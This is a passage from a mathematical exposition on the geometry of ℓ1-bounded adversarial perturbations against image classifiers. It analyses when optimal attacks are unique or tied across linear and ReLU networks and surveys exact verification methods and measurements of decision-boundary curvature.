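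For x = (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the first two pixels can increase by at most 0.9 and 0.8. Together they can still use the whole budget, so the maximum stays at 3. The maximizers form the segment from (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which is 70% of the original edge.

In general, the budget runs out at some level of steepness c. Every pixel steeper than c is at its limit, every shallower pixel is unchanged, and the pixels with |wᵢ| = c share what remains. There are several maximizers when at least two of these pixels have room and the remaining budget cannot fill them all. (If the budget exceeds the total room of all pixels with nonzero slope, the attacker can leave the surplus unused or spend it on pixels with zero slope.)

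The box can therefore create a tie as well as remove one. With w = (3, 2, −2, 1) and the image (0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2), the unconstrained problem has the single maximizer (1, 0, 0, 0). Inside the box, the first pixel can increase by only 0.4, which leaves 0.6 of the budget for the next two pixels. The second can increase by at most 0.3 and the third can decrease by at most 0.5, so the second can use any amount from 0.1 to 0.3 while the third uses the rest. Every such split gives the same objective value, 2.4.

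The same filling order also finds the smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) replaces the classifier with its linear approximation and pushes the pixels to their limits, steepest first, until the approximate margin reaches zero. In the first boxed example, let b = −2.8. Filling the first two pixels raises the margin by 2.1, and the third must then move by 0.35 to raise it by the remaining 0.7. The radius is 1.05, compared with about 0.93 without the box. At a budget of 1, ignoring the box would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that an attack exists.

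### How many pixels change

Croce and Hein work out how many pixels the best boxed perturbation changes when the image is uniformly random. Each pixel's room is then an independent random number between 0 and 1, whichever direction its slope points in. The number of changed pixels, k, is the number of such draws needed for the sum to reach ε. The slopes decide which pixels come first but have no effect on the distribution of k. Its expected value is

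$$\mathbb{E}[k]=\sum_{m=1}^{n}P\bigl(z_1+\dots+z_{m-1}\le\varepsilon\bigr),$$

where the z's are the draws and the probability for m = 1, an empty sum, is 1. For ε = 12 and 3,024 pixels, Croce and Hein get about 24.67. Their simple lower bound gives 18.5. The size of the image hardly matters as long as it has many more than 25 pixels, because the attacker stops once the budget is gone.

The count can be quite different for real images, because their pixels are not uniformly random. It falls to 12 if every pixel is fully black or fully white, and rises to 120 if the steepest pixels each have room to change by only 0.1.

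Spreading the budget over more pixels also makes near-ties more common. Without the box, a tie has to involve the steepest pixels, where slopes drawn from a normal distribution are far apart. With the box, it involves the slopes around rank 25, which for 3,072 draws are about twenty times closer together than the two steepest. By the same kind of rough calculation, the eight-bit rounding scheme above would produce an exact tie around rank 25 in nearly 90% of cases, compared with 6% at the top. So with the box, a linear classifier with rounded weights may usually have several maximizers.

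The shape of the permitted set also makes an attack's choice of projection important. If the pixels with nonzero slope have enough room, every maximizer of a flat margin uses the whole budget and so lies on the surface of the ball. Croce and Hein's exact projection shrinks every pixel's change by the same amount λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest to the box. It chooses λ so that the sizes of the changes add up to the budget. Earlier attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box, which leaves some of the budget unused.

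In the first boxed example, suppose the attack starts at δ = 0 and takes the step (3, 3, −2, 1). Projecting onto the ball gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and clipping to the box then gives (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0), where w·δ = 2.1. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box uses λ = 1.7 and gives the maximizer, (0.4, 0.3, −0.3, 0), where w·δ = 2.7. In a simulation with random images and slopes, Croce and Hein also found that for steps that changed fewer than about 50 pixels, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while projecting and then clipping ended far inside it.

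### A large face that random search misses

Sampling the ball uniformly at random almost never finds an attack that depends on a single pixel value, and it also does badly when many pixels tie. In the extreme case, all n = 3,072 pixels of an image have slope +1 or −1. Without the box, the maximizers then fill a face of dimension 3,071, the largest that a nonzero w allows, and the maximum of w·δ is ε.

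Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005), in *A Probabilistic Approach to the Geometry of the $\ell_p^n$-Ball*, give exact formulas for the moments of one coordinate of a uniformly random point. For the ℓ1 ball of radius ε, the mean square of a coordinate is 2ε²/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Flipping the sign of any coordinate maps the ball onto itself, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and w·δ has mean zero. Its standard deviation is

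$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}}\;\approx\;0.026\,\varepsilon$$

when n = 3,072 and ‖w‖₂ = √3072. The maximum is about 39 standard deviations above the mean. A standard tail bound (Chernoff's) shows that the probability of reaching even half the maximum is below 10⁻⁹².

Random points fall short because they use about half their budget in the wrong direction, since each pixel's change is as likely to lower the margin as to raise it. *Anti-concentration of polynomials* (2021) describes how to draw them by picking a random point on the surface and scaling it by U^(1/n), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. For n = 3,072, the median scaling factor is 0.9998, so a typical random point uses nearly the whole budget. The box would change little on a mid-grey image, since at ε = 12 a random point moves each pixel by about 0.004 on average.

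The ties help somewhat. If only one pixel had a nonzero slope, of size 1, the maximum would still be ε, but the standard deviation would fall by a factor of about 55, to roughly 0.0005ε. An attacker who knows the gradient doesn't need the ties. From δ = 0, a step along w of at least ε/n per pixel, projected onto the ball, ends at the centre of the maximizing face. A gradient search also can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, because every local maximum of an affine function on a convex set is global.

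## Piecewise linear networks: unions of polytopes

In deep networks built from the most common type of hidden unit, the margin over the ball consists of finitely many affine pieces. The rule for one flat boundary applies to each piece, but not directly to the whole ball, because the margin is not affine over all of it.

### Linear regions

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is active if its output is positive. On any set of inputs that activate exactly the same units, each active unit outputs its weighted sum plus its constant, and every other unit outputs zero. Each layer is then an affine function of the previous one, so the logits are affine functions of the input.

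Every unit also contributes one linear inequality, which restricts its sum to one side of zero. Inside the box, these inequalities define a polytope, called a linear region. A network with s hidden units has at most 2ˢ linear regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in the literature, which can give different counts for the same network. Here, a linear region is a full-dimensional set of inputs with the same active units, together with its boundary.

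Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, prove that these regions fit together face to face, and that intersecting them all with the same polytope preserves this property. They need this for the box of valid images, but the ℓ1 ball is also a polytope, so the result covers the permitted set. Their proof covers fully connected layers, and they note that it extends to convolutions, skip connections and pooling.

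### One face from each piece

Within a linear region, the margin is the largest of K − 1 affine functions, one for each wrong class. Dividing the region by which of these functions is largest, then intersecting each part with the ball and the box, gives polytopes on which the margin is affine. The maximizers of an affine function on a polytope form a face, which may be a single vertex or, if the function is constant, the whole polytope.

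Let M be the largest margin on any piece. Only pieces on which the margin reaches M contain maximizers, and the maximizers on each such piece form a face of it. There are finitely many pieces, so the maximizer set is a finite union of polytopes.

For a simple case, take two pixels, a budget of 1 and the margin

$$m=0.3-|u+v-0.4|.$$

Two hidden units are enough to build it, because |t| is the sum of the ReLU outputs for t and −t. The line u + v = 0.4 separates two linear regions. The margin decreases with distance from the line on both sides, so the maximizers in each region are the part of the line that lies in the ball. This is the segment from (0.7, −0.3) to (−0.3, 0.7), where the margin is 0.3.

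Under a single affine margin, every maximizer uses the whole budget unless the box constraint prevents it, but here only the two endpoints of the segment do. The perturbations (0.4, 0), (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.4) use 40% of the budget, and scaling them up lowers the margin. The segment also contains sparse and dense perturbations, since (0.4, 0) changes one pixel and (0.2, 0.2) changes both equally.

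The pieces of a maximizer set need not touch or have the same dimension. Keep the true class's logit at 0, call the margin above logit A, and add two more wrong classes:

$$B=0.3-\max(0,\,u+v+0.6),\qquad C=0.3-|u+0.3|-|v-0.3|.$$

None of the three logits exceeds 0.3. A reaches this value on the segment, B on the whole rectangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, −1), (0.2, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.2), and C only at the point (−0.3, 0.3). The maximizer set therefore has three separate parts, of dimension one, two and zero. The rectangle fills 20% of the ball. The network's seven hidden units allow up to 128 regions, but only 8 have interiors that overlap the interior of the ball.

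Other losses also produce unions of polytopes. Under the clipped margin loss, each piece contributes its points with a margin at or above the cap, if M reaches the cap. Under the misclassification loss, each piece contributes its points with a positive margin, so the resulting polytope lacks the parts of its boundary where the margin is zero. In the example with A alone, the successful attacks form the strip where u + v lies between 0.1 and 0.7, which fills 30% of the ball.

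### When checking the vertices is enough

If the margin is convex over the whole ball, it reaches its maximum at one or more of the 2n vertices. The set of maximizers is a union of whole faces of the ball, because a convex function that reaches its maximum in the interior of a face is constant on that face. For a CIFAR-10 image without the box constraint, an attacker could find the maximum by running the classifier 6,144 times, once per vertex.

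The margin is convex when the logits are linear, as in the earlier example with two boundaries. It is also convex for a network with one hidden layer if each unit's weight for the true class is no larger than its weight for any wrong class, because the margin is then a maximum of sums of convex functions.

A useful classifier is unlikely to have this property for all images. With two classes, the margin for images of one class is the negative of the margin for images of the other. If both margins are convex, both must be affine, so a nonlinear network can have a convex margin for at most one of the two classes.

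Without convexity, checking only the vertices can miss many perturbations that cause misclassification. In the example with A alone, the margin is −0.3 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and −1.1 at the other two vertices, so the classifier is correct at all four. It is still wrong for 30% of the perturbations in the ball.

The box makes the shortcut impractical even for a convex margin. The maximum still lies at a vertex of the permitted set, but the box gives this set far more vertices than the ball has. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 12, each vertex shifts 24 of the 3,072 pixel values up or down by 0.5, so there are about 10⁶⁷ vertices. The attacker can rank the pixels and go straight to the best vertex only if the margin is affine.

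### Cross-entropy on a linear region

Cross-entropy is not affine on a linear region, but it is convex there. Move along a straight line inside a region and let bᵢ be the rate at which logit i changes. The second derivative of cross-entropy along the line is

$$\sum_i p_i b_i^2-\Bigl(\sum_i p_i b_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class i. This is the variance of the rates, so it is never negative. The maximum over each region is therefore at a vertex of the polytope that remains after the ball and the box have cut the region.

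If cross-entropy reaches its maximum in the interior of a face, it must be constant on that face, so the variance must be zero in every direction along it. Because all the probabilities are positive, every logit must then change at the same rate, which keeps the differences between logits constant on the face. For a classifier with ten classes, this imposes nine equations for each direction along the face, whereas the margin loss usually imposes only one. The maximizer set is still a finite union of polytopes, but faces of positive dimension should be rarer than under the margin loss.

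In the example with three wrong classes, the margin loss reaches its maximum on a point, a segment and a rectangle. Cross-entropy has a single maximizer, (−0.3, 0.3), where its value is 1.385, because the other two wrong logits are closer to the largest one there than anywhere else on these three sets. All three wrong logits are constant on the part of the segment between (−0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.3), so cross-entropy is also constant there, at the lower value of 1.322.

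### Exact ties under a random change

For a linear classifier, random slopes with a joint density give a single maximizer with probability 1. A version of this holds for any continuous loss F, including the loss of a deep network. Add a small random linear term c·δ and let h(c) be the new maximum:

$$h(c)=\max_{\delta}\;\bigl[F(\delta)+c\cdot\delta\bigr].$$

For each fixed δ, the expression in brackets is affine in c. As a maximum of affine functions, h is convex, and a convex function is differentiable almost everywhere. Suppose δ* is a maximizer for some c. Then for every other value c′,

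$$h(c')\;\ge\;F(\delta^*)+c'\cdot\delta^*\;=\;h(c)+(c'-c)\cdot\delta^*.$$

Each maximizer δ* is the slope of a plane that touches the graph of h at c and stays on or below it. Two different maximizers would give two such planes, so h would have a kink at c. Kinks occur only on a set of zero volume, so if c has a probability density, the maximizer is unique with probability 1, however small c is.

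In the example with A alone, adding the term 0.001u leaves (0.7, −0.3) as the only maximizer. A small term c₁u + c₂v preserves the tie if and only if c₁ = c₂.

Adding c·δ to the margin loss is equivalent to subtracting it from the true class's logit, so the argument describes a slightly different classifier. With the clipped margin loss, however, a small change to the logits leaves most of the clipped region tied at the cap, so the random term breaks the tie only if it is added after clipping.

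A unique maximizer must be a vertex of its piece, so at least n independent linear conditions hold there with equality. If it changes s pixels and uses the whole budget, n − s + 1 of these conditions come from the ball, because n − s pixels stay unchanged and the sizes of the changes add up to ε. The other s − 1 must come from pixels that have reached 0 or 1 and from boundaries between pieces. A linear classifier has no such boundaries, so its unique maximizer leaves at most one changed pixel short of 0 or 1. A deep network can have a unique maximizer that changes 1,000 pixels without pushing any of them to 0 or 1, but at least 999 boundaries must meet at that point.

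### Networks in which ties persist

The random term gives every pixel its own direct connection to the logits. Many networks have no such connection, and changing their weights may not break a tie. If u + v in the example is replaced by au + bv, for any a and b close to 1, the maximizers still form a segment because the network depends on the input only through one weighted sum.

Let k be the rank of the first layer's weight matrix, which is at most the number of units in that layer. If k is less than n, the attacker can change the image in n − k independent directions without affecting any logit. A maximizer that does not use the whole budget and has no pixel at a limit then belongs to a polytope of maximizers with dimension at least n − k. If the maximizer uses the whole budget and changes s pixels, none of them at a limit, the dimension is at least s − 1 − k.

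Networks of this kind are common in research on exact verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of networks with 250 units per layer, some of which classify CIFAR-10 images. Those images have 3,072 input dimensions, so at least 2,822 independent input directions have no effect on the output of the networks that classify them.

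A low rank also ties dense perturbations to sparse ones. Take any perturbation and look for the smallest one, in the ℓ1 norm, that gives the first layer the same sums. Without the box, this is a linear program with k independent equations, and it has a solution with at most k nonzero entries. The new perturbation is no larger than the old one and produces the same logits. So for every successful dense attack on a network with 250 first-layer units, there is an equally good attack that changes at most 250 pixel values, whatever the later layers compute. (The box can force the attacker to change more.)

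The maximizer can be unique even when the rank is low. For example, the margin 3u + v − 1 depends only on one weighted sum of two pixels, but its only maximizer in the ℓ1 ball of radius 1 is (1, 0). Moving from that point either way along the line where 3u + v stays constant leaves the ball.

Inactive units have a similar effect within a region. If only j units of some layer are active throughout a region, the logits there depend on at most j weighted sums of the pixels. If none is active, the logits are constant and the region is a plateau, as the rectangle is for logit B. If a plateau attains the maximum margin, a full-dimensional set of perturbations ties for the maximum.

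Exact ties under the margin loss thus seem likely when the first layer is narrow and the best perturbations leave budget unused, and unlikely when the first layer has full rank and nothing forces its weights to be equal. In both cases, near-maximizers fill a region, so the difference is smaller in practice. A ReLU network has finitely many slopes, so the margin changes by at most some constant L per unit of ℓ1 distance. Every permitted perturbation within τ/L of a maximizer therefore has a margin within τ of the maximum. In the example with A alone, L is 1, and the perturbations with margins within 0.01 of the maximum form a band that contains the segment and covers 1% of the ball.

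### Measurements of linear regions

The effect of these linear regions on an attack depends on their size. If one region contained the whole permitted set, the margin would be a maximum of affine functions there, and for two classes the flat-boundary rule would fully describe the maximizers. If the regions are small, the permitted set spans many of them, and finding the global maximizers requires comparing the maxima from each region.

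In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) examined the regions around test images. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. Each region of such a network is the solution set of 4,640 inequalities, of which 3,072 come from the hidden units and 1,568 from the limits on the 784 pixels. Many are redundant, but identifying them requires solving a separate linear program for each inequality.

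For each of 1,000 test images, researchers counted how many classes the network assigns within the linear region containing the image. For each class, they searched the region for the input with the highest probability of that class. If the network assigns that input to the class, the class occurs in the region. This search is easier than maximizing cross-entropy because the log-probability of a chosen class is concave on a region, so any local maximum is also global.

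The table gives the average number of classes per region. Batch normalization rescales the sums in each layer during training, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units.

| Data and learning rate | Plain network | Batch normalization | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.001 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, 0.0001 | 8.77 | 2.62 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 7.81 | 9.98 | 2.90 |

The MNIST networks all classify between 97.5% and 98.3% of test images correctly, but some have almost no decision boundaries in these regions and others have boundaries between nearly all ten classes. Zhang and Wu point out that this contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network is unlikely to assign different classes to two points in the same linear region.

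The counts cover whole regions, so they do not show that an attacker can reach these boundaries within the usual budget. For each image, Zhang and Wu also measured the distance to the farthest of the ten best inputs. On CIFAR-10, the average was between 20.9 and 27.1 with pixel values from −1 to 1, or between 10.4 and 13.5 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Assuming this is Euclidean distance, as in the rest of their calculations, these inputs are far outside the permitted set. With an ℓ1 budget of 12 and no pixel moving by more than 1, the Euclidean length of a perturbation is at most √12, about 3.5. Boundaries with other classes may be much closer.

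Zhang and Wu also found that neighbouring regions have similar slopes. They moved away from each image in 100 random directions that initially left its logits unchanged, and compared the slopes in the regions they entered. In most of these regions, the gradient of the difference between the two leading logits had nearly the same direction, although batch normalization weakened the similarity slightly. Where slopes are similar, the same pixels tend to have the largest slopes, so regions close to the image probably favour similar perturbations.

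Their CIFAR-10 network also has input pixels that have no effect on its output. Its first layer applies 3-by-3 filters with stride 2 and no padding. On a 32-by-32 image, the filters fit at 15 positions along each axis, covering only 31 rows and 31 columns. The remaining row and column contain 189 pixel values, which an attacker with unused budget can change without altering the loss.

### Computing the whole set

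The derivation suggests finding the maximizers exactly by listing all regions that meet the permitted set, solving K − 1 linear programs on each and keeping the faces that reach the highest margin. Several algorithms list regions by moving from one to its neighbours, but there may be too many regions to list. The upper bound on the number of regions for Zhang and Wu's MNIST network, 2³⁰⁷², has 925 digits, although the actual number is probably far smaller.

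Stargalla and colleagues show that even counting the regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. A fast algorithm for it would also solve every other problem in a large class of counting problems that probably have no fast solution. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard just to decide whether a network computes anything other than a single affine function.

An attacker does not always need all the regions. Jordan and colleagues' GeoCert algorithm finds the robustness radius by searching outwards from the image. It computes the distance from the image to each side of its region and queues the sides, nearest first. If the nearest side in the queue is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the radius. Otherwise the algorithm removes that side, adds the sides of the region behind it to the queue and repeats the check. For the ℓ1 norm, each distance can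 be computed by solving a linear program. The published version stops at the first boundary it reaches, but continuing until the next side in the queue is farther away than the radius would give every smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. On networks with 40 or 70 hidden units, it took between 1.3 and 21.9 seconds per image on average. On a network with three layers of 20 units, trained differently, it did not finish within five minutes. The exact smallest ℓ2 perturbations were on average 31.6% shorter than those found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known gradient method.

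Mixed-integer programming was faster when both methods ran to completion. It describes each hidden unit with a variable a that is 0 or 1. If z is the unit's sum, y its output, and l < 0 < u are known bounds on z, the conditions

$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le z-l(1-a)$$

force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The ℓ1 budget is also easy to express. The attacker writes the perturbation as p − q, with no negative entries in p or q, and requires all their entries to add up to at most ε. A solver can then maximize fᵢ − f_y for each wrong class i in turn, and the highest result is M.

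The same program can produce the whole maximizer set. Once the solver has found M, it can record the values of all the 0/1 variables, exclude that combination and run again until the maximum falls below M. Each combination that reaches M corresponds to one polytope. The number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of units, and Liang and colleagues say that solving exactly by mixed-integer programming is feasible only for small cases, even when computing just the radius.

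Reachability methods offer another route. They push a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and split it wherever a unit is active on one part and inactive on another. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes versions that represent the parts as polyhedra or as star sets, an equivalent form that is quicker to transform. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verification tool NNV can use exact analysis to construct all the inputs that violate a required property. These inputs are the maximizers of the misclassification loss if the property is correct classification and an attack exists, and the maximizers of the margin loss if the property is a margin below M.

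Some polytope representations suit the ℓ1 ball poorly. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) stores a table with a row for each highest-dimensional face of a polytope and a column for each vertex. For the ℓ1 ball, this table has 32 rows and 10 columns with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² rows before the first split with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

The networks in the 2026 verification competition range from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units, to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools did not necessarily solve all of these problems. They also check only whether any permitted input violates the property, which is a simpler problem. Repeating the check with different thresholds would locate M but not list the maximizers.

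Even this yes-or-no question remains difficult at the scale of CIFAR-10. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in 2026, on six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks, it left 2,994 undecided, including 14.33% of the tasks for one CIFAR-10 network. The perturbation limits ranged from 1/255 to 8/255, which are typical of ℓ∞ budgets. The competition's older file format lacked general linear constraints, which made an ℓ1 budget awkward to state. The format's new version removes this obstacle.

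Rounding errors make exact ties especially hard to establish. The organizers of the 2026 competition stopped allowing any tolerance in the input conditions, because loosening them can create a counterexample to a property that holds. They also put counterexamples that meet the output conditions only to within 10⁻⁴ in a separate category. Similarly, when two polytopes have margins that agree to within the tolerance of a solver that uses rounded numbers, the solver can show that both contain near-maximizers, but proving an exact tie would take exact arithmetic on the network's stored weights.

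## Curved boundaries in deep networks

For a ReLU network, the maximizers form a union of polytopes because the margin is affine on each piece of the input space. Networks with smooth hidden units have curved margins. Curvature can reduce an edge of tied maximizers to a single point or to its two endpoints, depending on which way the boundary bends.

### Bending a tied edge

Take two pixels, a budget of 1 and no box constraint, and let the attacker maximize

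$$h(u,v)=u+v-a(u-v)^2,$$

where the constant a controls the curvature. The problem is easier in the coordinates s = u + v and t = u − v. The ℓ1 norm |u| + |v| equals the larger of |s| and |t|, so the ball becomes a square on which s and t both run from −1 to 1, and the function becomes h = s − at². The best s is always 1, which puts the perturbation on the edge between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

If a = 0, t has no effect, so every point on the edge, sparse or dense, is a maximizer with h = 1. If a is above 0, any difference between the two pixels lowers h, so the only maximizer is the densest perturbation, (0.5, 0.5). If a is below 0, a larger difference raises h, so the maximizers are the two sparsest perturbations, the vertices (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both have h = 1 + |a|, and h falls to 1 halfway between them. They tie exactly only because h treats both pixels alike.

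Slight curvature hardly matters in practice. With a = 0.01, every point on the edge is within 0.01 of the maximum. On a ball of radius ε, the curvature changes h along the edge by at most |a|ε², so halving the attacker's budget ε cuts the effect to a quarter.

Now let the margin be h − c and count a tie as an error, so the classifier is wrong wherever h ≥ c. As before, a higher sparsity measure means a more even split between the two pixels.

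| a | c | Where the classifier is wrong | Share of ball | Sparsity measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | One part around (0.5, 0.5) | 1.1% | 1.35 to 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.9 | A strip along the whole edge | 5.0% | 1 to 1.41 |
| −1 | 0.9 | One part, widest near the two vertices | 21.7% | 1 to 1.41 |
| −1 | 1.5 | Two parts, at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3.5% | 1 to 1.26 |

In the last row, the two parts are separate because any path between them must cross the line u = v, where h is at most 1. The parts join when c falls to 1. All points in both parts maximize the misclassification loss, and none changes the two pixels equally.

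A smooth margin can also peak along a curve. For instance, 0.001 − (u² + v² − 0.04)² reaches its maximum on the whole circle of radius 0.2, which is not a finite union of polytopes. The circle includes the sparse perturbation (0.2, 0) and a dense one at approximately (0.14, 0.14).

### Conditions at a smooth maximizer

Suppose a maximizer δ of a smooth loss L lies on the surface of the ball, and write gᵢ for the slope of the loss in pixel i at that point. Without the box, there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

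$$g_i=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)\ \text{ if }\delta_i\neq 0,\qquad |g_i|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }\delta_i=0.$$

At a maximizer, all changed pixels have slopes of the same size, and no unchanged pixel has a steeper one. Otherwise, as with a flat boundary, shifting a little of the change to a steeper pixel would raise the loss. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the slopes have to be equal in size only for changed pixels that still have room to move. A pixel already at 0 or 1 can have a steeper slope that points out of this range.

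Pixels with equal slopes satisfy this first-order condition, but they give a whole face of tied perturbations only if their slopes stay equal as the attacker moves along the face. They do at a flat boundary, because an affine function has the same gradient everywhere. In the example with a = 1, the gradient is (1, 1) at (0.5, 0.5) but (0.6, 1.4) at (0.6, 0.4). The second pixel is steeper at (0.6, 0.4), so the attacker gains by moving back toward the maximizer, where the loss is 1 instead of 0.96.

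A second-order condition accounts for this change in the slopes. Let d be a direction along the face, so that it leaves the unchanged pixels alone and keeps the ℓ1 norm constant. The first-order change in the loss along d is zero because the slopes are equal, and the attacker can move both ways. A maximizer therefore requires

$$d^\top H d\le 0$$

for every such d, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) has the gradient (1, 1) for every a, so it always passes the first-order test. Along d = (1, −1), the second-order expression is −8a. The point passes if a is zero or positive and fails if a is negative, where it is the lowest point on the edge.

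The condition also limits how far the change can spread for a given curvature. Directions along the face are perpendicular to the gradient, so they are tangent to the surface of constant loss. If the loss is the margin and the budget equals the robustness radius, that surface is the decision boundary. A surface in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, which measure how much it bends in mutually perpendicular directions along it. Here a curvature is positive if the boundary bends around the image, as a sphere centred on the image would.

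Suppose p of these curvatures are positive at a smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes k pixels, and the margin has a nonzero gradient there. The face has k − 1 independent directions, and the boundary cannot curve positively along any direction in the face, so k ≤ n − p, again assuming no box constraint. In the example with a = −1, one curvature is positive and n is 2, so the smallest perturbation can change only one pixel.

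### Measured distances and curvature

Pictures of a boundary depend heavily on the directions of the slice. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reproduces four two-dimensional slices of one network's boundary near one image. The boundary is highly curved in two of them, flat in a third, and very far from the image in the fourth, which uses two random directions.

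Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they looked for a short perturbation that fools the network, then for the next shortest one perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. Within the subspace formed by the first few directions, they drew 100 random directions and searched along each for the boundary. They did this for two architectures, each trained with and without adversarial examples.

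All the distances are Euclidean (ℓ2), so they are only indirect evidence about ℓ1 maximizers. The table shows how many of the 100 images each network in one pair still classified correctly at several perturbation lengths. Each count comes from dividing the accuracy that Paiton and colleagues report at that length by the network's accuracy on unmodified images.

| ℓ2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
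|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

In the standard network, the boundary was within 0.5 along the tenth direction for every image. The distance kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with most of the growth in the first few. Distances along the random directions also grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the chosen directions than along either of them.

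Some of these results also apply to the ℓ1 budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ1 norm is at most √3072, or about 55.4, times the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 therefore has an ℓ1 norm of at most about 5.5, which is within the usual budget of 12. In the standard network, the tenth direction was no longer than 0.1 for 12 of the 100 images. Because the search finds directions in roughly increasing order of length, those images probably have ten perpendicular attacks within the ℓ1 budget. At length 0.25 the bound is 13.9, which exceeds the budget, so the table alone is not enough to establish that an attack fits.

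The number of directions is itself evidence against a flat boundary. If a boundary is flat and the first perturbation is the shortest, every perpendicular direction runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. Ten classes with flat boundaries would allow at most nine such directions, ignoring the box. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, so the boundary must bend towards the image or consist of many separate stretches around it. (This assumes that their solver came close to the shortest perturbation each time.)

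The box of valid pixel values limits these measurements in two ways. Paiton and colleagues report distances only where the boundary lay inside the box, which was true for at least 40% of the random directions for the standard network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. The missing boundary points are probably farther away on average, which would make the reported growth slower than the actual growth. On MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, the solver found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images.

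Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images to measure curvature. Their main text mentions 50 boundary points, but an appendix describes ten directions for each image, which would give 500. They found both positive and negative principal curvatures at every boundary point. The average curvature in standard networks tended to be negative, so the wrong class's region bulges towards the image on balance. Curvature was larger along the directions their attack found than along random ones, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

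If the same mixture occurs at ℓ1 maximizers, neither the case with a above 0 nor the case with a below 0 describes the whole neighbourhood. The boundary would favour spreading the change over some groups of pixels and concentrating it within others. But a face of the ℓ1 ball involves particular combinations of pixels. Paiton and colleagues did not measure the curvature along those combinations, which can differ from the average over 3,071 directions.

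They also tested earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is 1/r for a sphere of radius r. The errors they report for a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues all equal 1/(dr), where d is the number of dimensions. One spurious zero among otherwise correct curvatures would cause the same error, which hardly matters for an image with 3,072 pixel values. A later formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli, as written, has smaller errors than the 2016 formula at a radius of 0.1 but far larger ones at radii of 1 and 10.

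### Curvature in a network made of flat pieces

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so its decision boundary is flat except at creases, where two pieces of the network meet. Away from these creases, the second-order test therefore gives zero in every direction and cannot distinguish a maximizer from a point that merely has equal slopes.

Creases can still have the same effect as curvature. Replace the square in the example with an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute:

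$$h=u+v-a|u-v|.$$

The maximizers are still the whole edge for a = 0, the point (0.5, 0.5) for a above 0, and the two vertices for a below 0. With a = 0.2, the gradient is (0.8, 1.2) on one side of the crease and (1.2, 0.8) on the other, and the maximizer lies on the crease. Neither gradient has equal components, but their average, (1, 1), does, so it satisfies the first-order condition. For ReLU networks in general, some weighted average of the gradients of the neighbouring pieces must satisfy this condition at a maximizer.

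To give a ReLU network a useful curvature, one has to choose a distance and measure how much the gradient changes over it. Over a very short distance, the attacker usually stays within a single linear region, where the gradient is constant. Over a longer one, many small changes in slope can add up to a gentle curve. Zhang and Wu's finding that neighbouring regions mostly have similar slopes is consistent with this.

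Paiton and colleagues avoided the choice by training networks with the exponential linear unit (ELU) activation. Like a ReLU, it leaves positive sums unchanged, but it replaces a negative sum z with eᶻ − 1, which removes the kink at zero. (Its second derivative still jumps at zero, but a sum is almost never exactly zero.) They found that the substitution had little effect on accuracy with or without attacks. Their curvature results are therefore direct evidence only about smooth networks. The researchers left a large-scale analysis of ReLU networks to future work.

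### The volume of a decision boundary

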